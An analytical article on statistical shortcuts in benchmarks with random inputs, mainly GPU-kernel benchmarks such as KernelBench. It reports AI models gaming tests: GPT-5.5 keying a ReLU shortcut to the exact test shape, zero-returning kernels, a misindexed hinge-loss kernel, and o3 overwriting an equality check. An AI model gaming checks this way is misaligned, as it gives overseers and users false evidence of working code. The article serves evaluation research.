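# Statistical shortcuts in benchmark input distributions: when random test inputs let trivial answers pass

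## What a test on random inputs measures

A benchmark is a set of tasks with an automatic way of scoring attempts at them. Researchers use benchmarks to compare programs, algorithms and AI models. Many benchmarks run each attempt on randomly generated inputs and check the outputs. A benchmark's input distribution is the rule for drawing those inputs, including how likely each one is. The simplest rule, and a common one, is a uniform distribution, which makes every value in a given range (or every object in a given set) equally likely.

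Random inputs are easy to generate, but they are also regular, sometimes in ways the test's author never considered. The sum of a long list of random numbers barely changes from one list to the next. Numbers between 0 and 1 are never negative, so a program for ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged, can return its input as is and pass. A shortcut is a method that scores well on the test inputs without doing the work the test's makers intended. Shortcuts are dangerous when the test's input distribution differs from the target distribution, meaning the inputs on which people want the solution to work.

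### Scoring against a reference

Let f be the reference implementation, a trusted program whose output counts as right. Let g be the submitted solution and D the input distribution. The score of g is the probability that, on an input x drawn from D, its output lands close enough to the reference output:

score(g) = Pr( |g(x) − f(x)| ≤ a + r·|f(x)| ), with x drawn from D

The right-hand side of the inequality is the tolerance, the largest difference that still counts as correct. It has an absolute part, a, and a relative part, set by r, that grows with the size of the reference output. The *torch.allclose* function in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, applies this rule and requires every element of an output array to pass.

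The absolute part matters most when the reference output is small, and the relative part when it is large. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) sets both a and r to 0.001 for ordinary-precision arithmetic. A reference output of 1,000 then allows an error of 1.001, nearly all of it from the relative part. A reference output of 0.0005 allows an error of just over 0.001, nearly all of it from the absolute part, so an answer of zero passes. If a task's every output is this small, a program that always returns zero passes the test.

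A test cannot demand exact equality because computers round, and the rounding depends on the order of the additions. Kernels, small programs that each run one computation in parallel on a graphics processor (GPU), add numbers in a different order from the reference. Zhang and colleagues estimate that kernels that do the full computation pick up errors of around 0.0001 when summing about a million numbers, and several times that when such operations follow one another. When the researchers tightened both tolerances from 0.001 to 0.0001, the share of single-operation tasks that the model GPT-5.5 solved fell from 99% to 83%. They attribute the drop to tasks with large sums, where rounding alone comes near the stricter limit. A test maker therefore cannot shrink the tolerance until the shortcuts fail, because programs that do the full computation would fail too.

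Nobody can check f and g on every input, and no general method can decide whether two programs always agree. Ouyang, Guo and colleagues (2025) give this as their reason for random testing in *KernelBench*. Each of the benchmark's 250 tasks asks an AI model to replace some PyTorch code with something faster, and the two programs are compared on five random inputs. To see whether five was enough, they also tested 100 generated kernels on 100 inputs each. No kernel was right on some inputs and wrong on others. Fifty passed on every input in both tests, 19 gave wrong values on every input in both, and the other 31 crashed, failed to compile or returned an array of the wrong shape.

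That is fair evidence that a hundred draws add little to five, but it is no evidence about inputs outside D. A program that fails on a tenth of the inputs in D still passes five independent draws 59% of the time (0.9 to the fifth power). Extra draws make it more likely that the test catches such a program, but they cannot catch one whose failures all lie outside D.

### Why large random inputs look alike

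The mean of a random quantity is its average over very many draws. The standard deviation measures how far a draw typically falls from the mean. It is the square root of the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. A number drawn uniformly from 0 to 1 has mean 1/2, variance 1/12 and standard deviation about 0.289.

The law of large numbers describes the average of many such draws. If the draws are independent and come from the same distribution, the probability that their average lies within any given margin of the mean, however small, approaches 1 as the number of draws grows. *Central Limit Theorem and the Law of Large Numbers* (Orloff and Bloom, 2022) also gives the rate. The sum of n draws has n times the mean of a single draw but only √n times its standard deviation, so if the mean is not zero, the sum's standard deviation shrinks relative to its mean as n grows.

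Now consider a task whose input is a list of a million numbers, each drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, and whose correct output is their sum. The sum has a mean of 500,000 and a standard deviation of 1,000 × 0.289, or about 289. Let g be a program that never reads the list and always returns 500,000.

With a relative tolerance of 1% and no absolute tolerance, g can be off by about 5,000. That is more than 17 standard deviations, so g will in practice always pass. With a relative tolerance of 0.1%, it can be off by about 500, or 1.73 standard deviations. Sums of this kind closely follow a normal distribution, in which about 92% of draws fall within 1.73 standard deviations of the mean. If the benchmark requires a pass on five separate lists, g still passes all five roughly 65% of the time.

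A cruder argument doesn't use the bell curve. Statistics LibreTexts' *Law of Large Numbers for Continuous Random Variables* applies Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a finite variance, to the uniform case. For n numbers from 0 to 1, the chance that their average misses 1/2 by ε or more is at most 1/(12nε²). With a million numbers, this is at most 1 in 300 at the 1% tolerance and 1 in 3 at 0.1%. The bound is loose, since the true failure rate at 0.1% is about 8%, but it would still make a reader suspicious of the test.

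The length of the list matters as much as the tolerance:

| Numbers in the list | Mean of the sum | Standard deviation | Constant passes at 1% | Constant passes at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 2.9 | 14% | 1.4% |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 29 | 92% | 14% |
| 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 289 | always | 92% |
| 100,000,000 | 50,000,000 | 2,887 | always | always |

In each row the constant is half the length of the list, so it is a closed form, meaning an answer that comes from a fixed formula with no computation over the input. Lengthening the lists, even if the aim is a more demanding test, makes the test easier to pass with the formula.

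Whether the trick works depends entirely on D. A million copies of 0.9 add up to 900,000, and the constant misses by 44%. If the numbers instead run from −1 to 1, their sum has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of about 577, so the natural constant to try is zero. But the error is then the whole of the true sum, so zero fails at any relative tolerance below 100%.

The law of large numbers also applies to the test itself. As a benchmark draws more inputs, the measured pass rate converges to the true score under D, not to the score under the target distribution. Orloff and Bloom warn their students that averaging many readings from a faulty instrument yields "a highly accurate estimate of the wrong thing", and drawing many inputs from a badly chosen D does the same.

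### Four kinds of shortcut

Some benchmarks measure only whether the answers are right. Others, such as KernelBench, also time every solution that passes and report its speedup, which is the reference's running time divided by the submission's. A submission that takes half as long as the reference has a speedup of 2×. A shortcut can therefore improve a submission's correctness score, its speedup or both.

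On lists drawn from D, the constant 500,000 is as good as a real summation and far faster. It is wrong only on lists that D produces so rarely that no tester will encounter one.

A program can also be *right on common answers and wrong on rare ones*. If the task is to decide whether a whole number is prime, and the test numbers are drawn uniformly from 1 to 1,000,000, a program that always answers "not prime" is right about 92% of the time, because only 78,498 of those numbers are prime. Its failures lie inside D, and a large enough sample will contain many of them. But averaging obscures them because each answer counts in proportion to how often it comes up, so the program's score looks like that of a decent method with a few bugs.

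Other programs are *right everywhere but fast only on the test inputs*. A case from Zhang and colleagues comes close. The task is a running product along rows of 32,768 numbers, where each output is the product of all the numbers so far. With inputs between 0 and 1 the product shrinks quickly, and within about 150 steps it is too small for the computer's number format and becomes exactly zero. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that fills the output with zeros beforehand and abandons each row at that point, for a speedup of 4.3×. On a row of ones the loop would run to the end and return correct answers, with the saving gone. (It is not quite right everywhere, because an infinite or undefined value after the zero would make the reference output differ.)

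Finally, a program may be *right on every input because the task itself reduces to a constant*. One KernelBench task takes the largest entry in each row, which leaves one number per row, and then subtracts the mean of that single number, which is the number itself. The result is zero for every input, and the final step maps zero to zero. GPT-5.5 returned zeros and recorded a 34× speedup. Its answer is correct because the task never required the computation in its description, so no change to D would make the program fail the test.

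Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, use two terms that separate the two extremes. A benchmark has outcome validity if passing the check means that the solver completed the task, and task validity if completing the task requires the skill being tested. The constant 500,000 violates outcome validity, and the collapsing task violates task validity.

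In all four kinds, the program's output passes the check as written, and the program neither uses the answer key nor changes the grader. This distinguishes them from leaked answers and from tampering. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) cites an audit of leaked answers, which found that 63% of one model's successes on a software-repair benchmark came from known fixes. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* describes a case of tampering in which OpenAI's o3 overwrote the equality operator so that every comparison came out true.

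### Scores as evidence and as rewards

People read a benchmark score as a measure of capability. Zhu and colleagues found that KernelBench overstated agents' ability to write correct kernels by 31 percentage points, because its random tests covered too little. They also tried an agent that returned empty responses on the airline tasks of τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. Some of those tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that does not allow changes, and an agent passes them by doing nothing. The empty agent scored 38%, ahead of an agent built on GPT-4o. These tasks are not drawn at random, but as in the prime-number example, one answer is correct often enough to earn a substantial score by itself.

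Shortcuts distort headline figures by varying amounts, and the distortion is easy to exaggerate. GPT-5.5 had an average speedup of 1.43× under the standard KernelBench protocol. Corrections by Zhang and colleagues reduced this to 0.88×, which is slower than the reference code. Most of the drop came from timing the reference code at a fairer, faster setting. Extra input distributions mattered most on single-operation tasks, where they alone lowered the average speedup from 1.37× to 1.17×.

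The test matters more when its result becomes a training signal. In reinforcement learning, a model produces attempts, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely, whether or not that behavior was intended, as Rogero points out. *Dr. Kernel* (2026), which describes a system for training models to write fast kernels, treats such exploitation of the reward as a major failure mode. Its correctness reward comes from the same sort of test that KernelBench uses, a comparison with a reference on several random inputs. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) lists six types of hack that appeared in training, including kernels that merely copy a finished result and kernels whose output the program discards.

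Those two hacks fake the presence of a kernel and do not depend on the input distribution. They are evidence for the more general claim that training finds what a check misses. But the defenses against them do not stop shortcuts that exploit the input distribution. *Dr. Kernel*'s filter rejects any submission that never runs a kernel of its own, but it would accept a kernel that runs, ignores a million input numbers and writes the value 500,000.

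## A ReLU program tested only on positive numbers

KernelBench's ReLU task is an unusually clear case of a shortcut that exploits an input distribution. ReLU changes only negative numbers, but the task's inputs contained none, and GPT-5.5 wrote a program that returned its input unchanged.

### How KernelBench scores a kernel

Ouyang and colleagues divided their 250 tasks into three levels. Level 1 has 100 single operations, such as ReLU or a matrix multiplication. Level 2 has 100 chains of operations, which a good programmer can often fuse into one kernel to avoid the slow process of writing intermediate results to the GPU's main memory and reading them back. Level 3 has 50 complete neural networks.

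Each task is a short PyTorch file that contains the reference implementation and a function, *get_inputs*, that generates the test inputs. The function sets the shape of each input (the number of rows, columns and so on) and fills it with random values. The AI model gets the whole file in its prompt because the fastest kernel depends on the size and format of the data. The file also shows the model how the function will draw the test values.

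The model returns a replacement program, which has to match the reference within a set tolerance on five random inputs. *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (Shah and Shrestha, 2026) gives 0.01 as the common tolerance, while Zhang and colleagues give 0.0001 as the default. To measure speedup, KernelBench runs each program three times to warm up the GPU, then times another 100 runs and compares the averages. Its main metric, fast_p, is the share of tasks on which a model's program is correct and more than p times as fast as the reference. In February 2025, the best models matched PyTorch's speed on fewer than 20% of the tasks. In May 2026, GPT-5.5, with five attempts at each task, beat a faster configuration of PyTorch on 53%.

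Accounts of how KernelBench draws its input values also conflict. The example task in the February 2025 paper uses a normal distribution with a mean of zero, so about half the numbers are negative. *KernelBench v0.1*, a 2025 post by Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab announcing a revised version, also gives the normal distribution as the default. But Zhu and colleagues criticized the benchmark in July 2025 for its uniform inputs, and in July 2026 Zhang and colleagues, a group from Meta and Stanford, described the standard test inputs as uniform from 0 to 1. Each task has its own input function, so both descriptions may be right for different tasks or releases. Zhang and colleagues print the code of the ReLU task they used, which draws values uniformly from 0 to 1. With normal inputs, a program that returned its input unchanged would have failed on the first draw.

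### What GPT-5.5 wrote

The ReLU task's input has 4,096 rows and 393,216 columns, or about 1.6 billion numbers. GPT-5.5's program first checks whether the input has these dimensions. If it does, the program returns the input unchanged. Otherwise, it calls a real ReLU kernel, which the model also wrote. The program recorded a speedup of 374×, the highest that Zhang and colleagues saw in the benchmark.

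The shortcut is fast because it avoids memory traffic. A real ReLU kernel has to read 1.6 billion numbers and write as many back, about 13 gigabytes altogether, while the shortcut returns data that is already in memory. An earlier fix to the benchmark had increased this advantage. According to the v0.1 post, the original ReLU task took PyTorch only 0.013 milliseconds on an H100 GPU, so the fixed overhead of launching a kernel could hide any difference in quality. The Stanford group sensibly enlarged the task until it took 6.97 milliseconds. But skipping the work takes the same few microseconds at any size, so the larger task raised the share of the runtime that the shortcut could save from almost none to nearly all.

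The program's output is exactly right on numbers from 0 to 1, so neither a tighter tolerance nor more draws would have exposed it. Someone who suspected overfitting to the test might try other input shapes, but the program handles those with its real kernel, which processes negative numbers correctly. A test catches the program only if it puts negative numbers into an array of exactly 4,096 by 393,216.

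Zhang and colleagues call this deliberate reward hacking, citing the shape check and the fallback as evidence. The code does show that the model built its shortcut around the test's exact configuration, but it is less clear whether the model broke any rule.

A few months later, in *RESOLVE*, Vedadi Gargary, Ebner and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol write a kernel for each of the 100 Level 1 tasks and retry until it passed KernelBench's tests. Two of the kernels did no computation. One was for ELU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and maps negative ones to values between −1 and 0, and the other was for hardtanh, which clips numbers to the range from −1 to 1. Neither function changes a number between 0 and 1, so a program that returned its input would pass for the same reason as the ReLU program.

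This is an inference, since Vedadi Gargary and colleagues say they do not know why the kernels were empty, and the kernels could have passed for another reason. METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025) discarded one suspiciously fast solution whose output array had probably been placed in memory that still held the reference's correct answer. That accident could happen with any input distribution. But few of the 100 tasks leave numbers from 0 to 1 unchanged, so if the accident explained both passes, it would be quite a coincidence that both empty kernels were for such tasks.

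### Four versions of every input

As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues' test generates an input as the task prescribes, then makes three more versions of the same shape, with every floating-point number multiplied by 3, 0.01 and −1 respectively. Integers and single-number settings don't change. Zeros stay zero, so a triangular or sparse matrix keeps its pattern.

The researchers first ran the reference on every version and dropped the 2 of 1,000 on which it crashed or gave infinite or undefined results. A submission has to match the reference on all the remaining versions. Timing uses only the original version, so the speedups stay comparable with earlier ones. The researchers can also test existing kernels without querying the models again.

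| Version | Range, if the task draws from 0 to 1 | What it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 to 1 | Ordinary bugs |
| × 3 | 0 to 3 | Overflow in approximate exponentials, rounding errors that build up in sums |
| × 0.01 | 0 to 0.01 | Underflow, division by a very small variance |
| × −1 | −1 to 0 | Mishandled negative numbers, including programs that return their input |

The right answer on the negated ReLU input is zero everywhere. GPT-5.5's program returns the negative numbers, so its largest error is 1.0, far above the allowed 0.001.

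Negation caught the most failures for every model at every level. The other two changes leave positive numbers positive, so a program that is right for all positive numbers passes both. Only about 30% of the failures that negation caught also showed up under one of the rescaled versions.

Rescaling catches a different sort of fault, and Zhang and colleagues give an example from a Level 2 task that ends in GroupNorm. This operation takes a group of numbers, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. GPT-5.5's kernel computed the variance as

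variance = (mean of the squares) − (square of the mean)

In exact arithmetic this equals the average squared distance from the mean, and the kernel has to read the data only once. But single-precision numbers carry only about seven significant digits. For numbers drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, the two terms are about 1/3 and 1/4, and the subtraction loses little accuracy. Numbers spread evenly between 999.5 and 1,000.5 have the same variance, 1/12 or about 0.083, but the terms are 1,000,000.083 and 1,000,000. Near a million, single-precision numbers are 0.0625 apart, so the formula returns 0.0625, which is a quarter too small. Computing the mean first and then averaging the squared distances from it avoids the problem but requires a second pass over the data.

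GPT-5.5's kernel had an error below 0.0001 on the original inputs, but its largest error rose to 0.236 on the tripled inputs and 0.089 on the shrunken ones. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the subtraction, but that can't be the whole explanation, because tripling every number multiplies both terms and their difference by 9, so the relative error stays about the same. But in this task, the kernel applies a curved function and adds a fixed bias before it normalizes. Rescaling the input therefore changes the balance between the mean and the spread, which may be what exposed the formula's flaw. A kernel that applied the same formula directly to its input might well pass all four versions. Adding 1,000 to every number would be a better test for that kernel.

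If a task draws its inputs from 0 to 1, each of the four versions still contains numbers of only one sign. A ReLU program could pass all four by checking only the first number, then returning the input if that number is positive and zeros if it is negative. The absolute tolerance also weakens the shrunken version. On numbers below 0.01, a ReLU program that returned nine-tenths of every right answer would be within 0.001 and pass. This version mostly tests operations that magnify small differences, such as normalization.

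Zhang and colleagues concede that a model could anticipate a fixed set of transformations, especially if it learns which ones it failed and gets another try. They suggest having an AI model read each kernel and devise inputs to break it.

Inputs of mixed sign would also have caught the ReLU program, provided the tester kept the shape. KernelBench v0.1 had already added a function, *rand_mix*, that draws from a pool of distributions. Some, such as the normal distribution and a uniform one from −1 to 1, produce both signs, but others, such as the exponential, produce only positive numbers and would let the shortcut through. The tasks do not use *rand_mix* by default. *KernelBenchX* (2026), a separate benchmark, tests each kernel on normal inputs and then again with about one number in a thousand multiplied by 50, to catch programs that work only on typical values.

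Changing the input distribution can catch a shortcut locked to one shape. Normally distributed inputs at the original shape would expose GPT-5.5's program as surely as negated ones, and they would also expose the program that looks at the first number. Zhang and colleagues write that varying shapes or distributions cannot catch such a shortcut, but this is true only of shapes.

### How much the shortcuts inflated the scores

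Zhang and colleagues ran seven models: GPT-5.5, three versions of Claude, two of Gemini, and Kimi K2.6. Each model had five independent attempts at each task, with no feedback between them, and the fastest correct attempt counted. This rule favors shortcuts, since a model that takes one in only one of its five attempts still gets credit for it. The rule also reduces the effect of the hidden tests, because when they disqualify a shortcut, the fastest remaining correct attempt counts instead. Even with the hidden tests, GPT-5.5 solved 99% of the Level 1 tasks.

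A task counts as affected by the hidden tests if at least one model's kernel passed the standard test but failed on one of the four versions. The hidden tests alone affected 29 of the 250 tasks (11.6%). Another 6 (2.4%) were affected by both the hidden tests and a second correction, which adjusted the reference's speed. Of the 29 tasks, 26 were in Level 1, where each task is a single operation and the step that the shortcut skips is often most of the computation. These figures pool seven models, so the rate for any one model is probably lower. They also include accidental numerical bugs like the GroupNorm formula, so they overstate how common deliberate shortcuts are.

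The ReLU program alone may explain much of the fall in GPT-5.5's Level 1 average from 1.37× to 1.17×. The average is a geometric mean, the nth root of the product of n speedups, so one speedup of 374× among 100 tasks raises it by a factor of 374^(1/100), or about 1.06. The whole drop is a factor of 1.17. If GPT-5.5's next-best ReLU kernel only matched PyTorch, the ReLU program would account for more than a third of the drop on a logarithmic scale. The program would have distorted an ordinary average far more, by adding 3.7 to it.

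The second correction was larger and has nothing to do with input values. Recent Nvidia GPUs have a mode called TF32, which rounds the numbers in a matrix multiplication to fewer digits and uses specialized circuits to multiply them much faster. KernelBench left it off for the reference, so a submission could look fast just by turning it on. On Level 2, enabling TF32 for the reference cut GPT-5.5's average from 1.67× to 0.88×, and the hidden tests then lowered it only to 0.85×. TF32 is the main reason for the overall fall from 1.43× to 0.88×, so using that fall to measure cheating on input values would greatly exaggerate the cheating.

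### The kernels that survived

After both corrections, 453 kernels still ran faster than the reference. Zhang and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, which had each written some of the kernels, to read the code of each one and judge whether it did the required computation. The two models agreed in flagging six kernels.

The researchers then reviewed the six by hand and cleared two, which had only fixed the length of a loop to match the test's dimensions. They classed the other four as hacks. One was a hinge-loss kernel that read its data along the wrong axis, and another was the running-product kernel that stops early at zero. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the third for a network that scales 32 vectors to length 1, joins them end to end and divides the result by its total length. The kernel always divided by √32 instead of calculating that length. This gives the right answer unless one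 of the vectors is zero, which never happened with the random inputs. In the fourth, Claude Sonnet 4.6 replaced a recurrent network's random starting state with zeros. After 512 steps the effect was smaller than the tolerance, and the speedup was only 1.02×.

Four in 453 is 0.9%, but that underestimates how many wrong kernels got through. GPT-5.5 alone flagged another 34, most of which the researchers describe as differences in edge cases, such as undefined values. Claude alone flagged another 8, which the researchers describe as incorrect algebraic simplifications that stay within tolerance on the hidden tests. Those 8 may not be intentional, but by that description they are wrong, and counting them brings the total to 12, or 2.6%. The audit also skipped every kernel slower than the reference.

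For the four tasks with genuine hacks, Zhang and colleagues tried a different remedy, which they call input-blind generation. They removed *get_inputs* and all the test's dimensions from the prompt, leaving only the reference code and a note on what each dimension stood for, such as batch size or sequence length. None of the new kernels contained the earlier faults.

This evidence is encouraging but limited. It covers four tasks, and the researchers describe no control in which the models tried again with the original prompt. A fresh attempt might have avoided some of the faults anyway, particularly the wrong axis in the hinge-loss kernel, which looks more like an accident than a deliberate choice. The method is also laborious because someone has to write the notes on dimensions by hand for each task.

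### Tuning to shapes and tuning to values

Zhang and colleagues allow a kernel to depend on the shape of the test inputs but not on their values. Their example is a Level 2 kernel that loops over exactly 64 channels. Because the number is fixed, the compiler can write out all 64 steps and keep intermediate results in the GPU's fastest storage, and the kernel runs 2.2 times as fast as PyTorch. With a variable number of channels, it would lose much of that gain. They argue that testing such a kernel on other shapes would measure its flexibility rather than the quality of the optimization. Vedadi Gargary and colleagues also assume fixed shapes, on the grounds that engineers tune, and often recompile, machine-learning kernels for the shapes they will be used on.

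Others disagree. Zhu and colleagues list untested shapes among KernelBench's flaws. *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) describes kernels that pass at the tested shape but fail at others, for instance because they mishandle leftover elements when the data does not divide evenly into blocks. Its method caught all 9 faulty kernels in a set of 24 and passed the 15 sound ones. This supports the method, but the set was built for the test, so the result doesn't show how common such faults are.

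Shah and Shrestha audited 2,638 AI-written kernels that another system's tests had accepted and found that 39.5% failed a check that doesn't depend on tolerance. Also counting kernels that won't run at a new shape raised the share only to 41.1%. That figure doesn't include wrong values at a new shape, so it doesn't settle how much shapes matter.

There is a good practical reason to treat shapes and values differently, though Zhang and colleagues do not give it. A program can check its input's shape by comparing a few integers, which takes almost no time, and switch to a general kernel if they don't match. To check that 1.6 billion numbers are all positive, it would have to read every one, which is already half the memory traffic of ReLU itself. Checking an assumption about values therefore usually adds significant overhead to an operation as simple as ReLU.

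By this standard, the two kernels that the researchers cleared look more questionable. If the 64-channel kernel received more than 64 channels, it would silently ignore the rest and return a wrong answer. The other kernel handles vectors of up to 128 numbers, which is enough for the test, but the reference code's default is 512. Both AI judges had flagged these kernels because the judges' instructions asked for code that works beyond the tested shapes, a stricter rule than the researchers applied.

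The line is also less clear for programs that depend on input values. A kernel for triangular matrices, for example, may skip the half that is always zero. Zhang and colleagues preserve this optimization by leaving zeros in place. The triangular structure is part of the task, whereas nobody meant to guarantee that the ReLU program would receive only positive numbers.

Ouyang and colleagues came close to guaranteeing positive inputs when they wrote that the input functions specify "the exact input tensors that the kernel needs to handle". Read literally, this makes GPT-5.5's program a valid answer to a badly posed task. One can object that a ReLU for positive numbers has no use, and that the same paper describes the values as random samples and only the shapes as fixed. Both readings are possible because the task file doesn't separate the properties a kernel may rely on from those that result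 from random sampling. A prompt that stated the shapes but withheld the rule for drawing values would match the distinction that Zhang and colleagues defend. Their input-blind prompts withhold the shapes too, so a model can no longer make the optimizations that they consider legitimate.

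## Programs whose output hardly depends on the input

GPT-5.5's ReLU program gave wrong answers for negative numbers, which a tester could catch by including negative inputs. Other KernelBench tasks are harder to test because the correct output barely changes from one random input to the next, so a program can pass even if it does the wrong computation or none.

### Averages that hide a wrong index

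The hinge loss measures the error of a program that sorts items into two classes. Each item has a label t, either +1 or −1, and the program predicts a number p. The loss is max(0, 1 − p·t), which is zero when p has the right sign and a magnitude of at least 1. KernelBench's task averages this loss over a 32,768 × 32,768 array P of random predictions and a list of 32,768 random labels.

The reference implementation pairs each label with a column. Kimi K2.6 wrote a kernel that pairs each label with a row:

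reference = mean over all i, j of max(0, 1 − P(i,j)·t(j))

kernel = mean over all i, j of max(0, 1 − P(i,j)·t(i))

These are different functions, yet the kernel passed with a speedup of 8.3×. Zhang and colleagues audited the fast kernels that passed their hidden tests and classed four as hacks, including this one.

The predictions are uniform from 0 to 1, so 1 − p·t always lies between 0 and 2 and the max never comes into play. Subtracting one formula from the other leaves

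kernel − reference = mean over all i, j of P(i,j)·(t(j) − t(i))

The bracket is zero for about half of the billion entries and +2 or −2 for the rest. Every entry with +2 has a mirror entry (with i and j swapped) with −2, so the average size of the predictions cancels exactly and only their random scatter remains. For N rows and columns, this scatter has a standard deviation of 1/(√6·N), or about 0.0000125. The correct output is close to 1, where an absolute and a relative tolerance of 0.001 together allow an error of about 0.002, which is 160 times the kernel's typical error.

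A program that ignored both arrays and returned 1.0 would do much worse than one that read both but paired their elements wrongly. The correct output is 1 minus roughly half the average label. The average of 32,768 random signs has a standard deviation of 0.0055, so the error from always returning 1.0 has a standard deviation of about 0.0028. The program would pass a single test about 53% of the time and five independent tests about 4% of the time. Five tests would therefore usually catch it, but they would not catch the program that pairs elements wrongly.

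Zhang and colleagues' extra versions of the input don't catch the kernel with the wrong index. The predictions and labels are both floating-point arrays, so tripling applies to both and raises the correct output to about 2.8. A program that always returns 1.0 then fails, but the kernel's typical error is still only about 0.00006, against a tolerance of nearly 0.004. Negation doesn't help either, because it flips the sign of both arrays and leaves every product the same.

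Zhang and colleagues explain the kernel's success by the law of large numbers, but they also write that the model exploited its knowledge that the inputs were all positive. The first explanation is enough, since normally distributed predictions would hide the error just as well. The error stays hidden because the predictions are independent of the labels, unlike in real use, where a classifier's predictions are supposed to match its labels. If every prediction had the same sign as its column's label and a size between 0 and 1, the correct loss would be about 0.5 and the kernel would return about 1.

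There is little sign that Kimi K2.6 meant to cheat. Most of the saving probably comes from not storing the billion-entry intermediate arrays, and a kernel with the right index would also avoid storing them. The mistake may even be in the reference, and the kernel arguably computes the intended result. The test code creates one label per item in the batch, which means one per row, but PyTorch pairs the labels with columns only because it aligns a list with an array's last dimension.

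In February 2025, METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed KernelBench's tasks and found that the results of loss functions and averages depend less on the random seed as the input grows. It repaired some of these tasks by randomizing the variance of the inputs. If a task computes the mean squared difference between two arrays of normally distributed numbers, both with mean zero and standard deviation s, the expected result is 2s². When s is always 1, the answer is always close to 2. If the test draws s at random between 1 and 2, the answer can be anything from 2 to 8, so no constant is close to every answer.

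This repair is easy, but it doesn't catch every shortcut. A plain average of numbers centered on zero stays near zero at any variance, though shifting all the numbers by a random amount would fix that. The repair also wouldn't expose the hinge-loss kernel, because the right and wrong answers would change together. And a program could estimate s from a sample. With METR's absolute tolerance of 0.01 and s = 1, about 720,000 pairs would be enough to pass almost every time. That is less than a tenth of a percent of the data in arrays as large as the hinge-loss task's.

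### Results too small to register

GPT-5.5's running-product kernel stops processing each row of 32,768 numbers once the product reaches zero, and leaves the rest of the row as zeros. The inputs are drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, so their natural logarithms average −1 and the product typically shrinks by a factor of e, about 2.72, at each step. The smallest positive number in the 32-bit format is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, or e to the power −103. A typical row therefore reaches zero after a little over 100 steps, and the slowest of the 32,768 rows takes about 150, so more than 99.5% of the correct output is zeros.

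Both AI models that judged this kernel for Zhang and colleagues called it a speed hack. Claude Sonnet 4.6 argued that with inputs of 1 or more, the kernel would leave zeros where the actual products belong. That is wrong because the kernel stops only when the running product is exactly zero. GPT-5.5 objected more narrowly, and correctly, that the output could be wrong if infinite or undefined values appear later in the row. For finite numbers, zero times anything is zero, so the kernel returns the same values as the loop would without the early exit.

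Zhang and colleagues agreed with the judges. They write that long runs of values above 1 would break the kernel's assumption, but such runs would make the kernel slower, not wrong. They also write that the product reaches zero in all four versions of the input, but it overflows when the numbers are tripled. The logarithms of the tripled numbers average ln 3 − 1, or about 0.1, so the product grows by about 10% per step and overflows after some 900 steps. According to a footnote in the same paper, the researchers dropped the tripled version of this task because the reference gave invalid results or errors. In every version used to test the kernel, the product reaches zero within about 150 steps, so no test made the kernel work through a whole row.

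Calling the kernel a "hack" seems too harsh. It relies on a property of the data, but it checks for that property as it runs, using one comparison per step, whereas the ReLU program never checked the signs of its inputs.

The 4.3× speedup is still misleading. The kernel gives each row to a single thread, which multiplies one number after another, and this could well be slower than PyTorch on rows where the running product never reaches zero. When the researchers removed the test inputs from the prompt, the model wrote a parallel scan, which divides the work on each row among many threads. Numbers between 0.999 and 1.001 would have made a better test, since their product stays close to 1 for all 32,768 steps. When the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab revised KernelBench, it replaced a related task that multiplied all the numbers along an axis, but it kept the running product task.

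Results can also be smaller than the tolerance even when the number format can easily represent them. Softmax turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1, by raising e to the power of each number and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. For a list of 16,384 numbers, the average share is 1/16,384, or about 0.00006. An absolute tolerance of 0.001 is about 16 times as large.

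Whether a program that returns only zeros can pass then depends on the input distribution. If the inputs are uniform from 0 to 1, the largest possible share is about 1.6 times the average, and zeros always pass. Tripling the inputs raises the limit to about 3.2 times the average, or 0.0002, and zeros still pass, as they do on the shrunken and negated versions. With standard normal inputs, about eight entries in each row exceed 0.001, so the all-zero program fails.

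Wafer's *Case Study* (2026) describes a real failure of this sort. Wafer, a start-up that works on AI-written kernels, had its agent combine a matrix multiplication, dropout (which sets random entries to zero) and softmax over 16,384 classes in one kernel for an AMD GPU. The kernel requested 65,792 bytes of fast on-chip memory, 256 more than the hardware has. The driver ran it anyway, and it returned garbage after 0.020 milliseconds. This output was within tolerance, and the kernel scored a speedup of 104.89×.

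The kernel's speed made the team suspicious. The matrix multiplication alone takes about 34 billion multiplications, and doing them in 0.020 milliseconds would require 1.7 quadrillion per second, more than the chip can perform. The kernel passed again when the team retested it with their existing safeguards. Wafer then added a check that runs the kernel several times on the same input and requires bit-for-bit identical outputs.

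That check catches a program that returns leftover memory contents, which change between runs, but not one that returns zeros every time. Removing the absolute tolerance for this task would catch both, because each share would then have to be correct to within 0.1%.

### Steps that cancel out

Three Level 2 tasks return zero whatever the input. GPT-5.5 recognized all three and returned an array of zeros. Zhang and colleagues give the reference times and the speedups, and dividing one by the other gives the running time of GPT-5.5's program:

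| Task | Steps | Why the output is zero | Reference time | Speedup | GPT-5.5's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem 23 | 3D convolution, GroupNorm, mean of all values | GroupNorm makes every group average zero | 1.54 ms | 71× | 0.022 ms |
| Problem 80 | Matrix multiplication, largest entry per row, subtract the row's mean, GELU | The mean of a single number is that number | 0.386 ms | 34× | 0.011 ms |
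| Problem 83 | 3D convolution, GroupNorm, minimum with 0, limit to the range 0 to 1, dropout | The minimum leaves nothing above 0, and the limit then raises everything below 0 to 0 | 4.27 ms | 235× | 0.018 ms |

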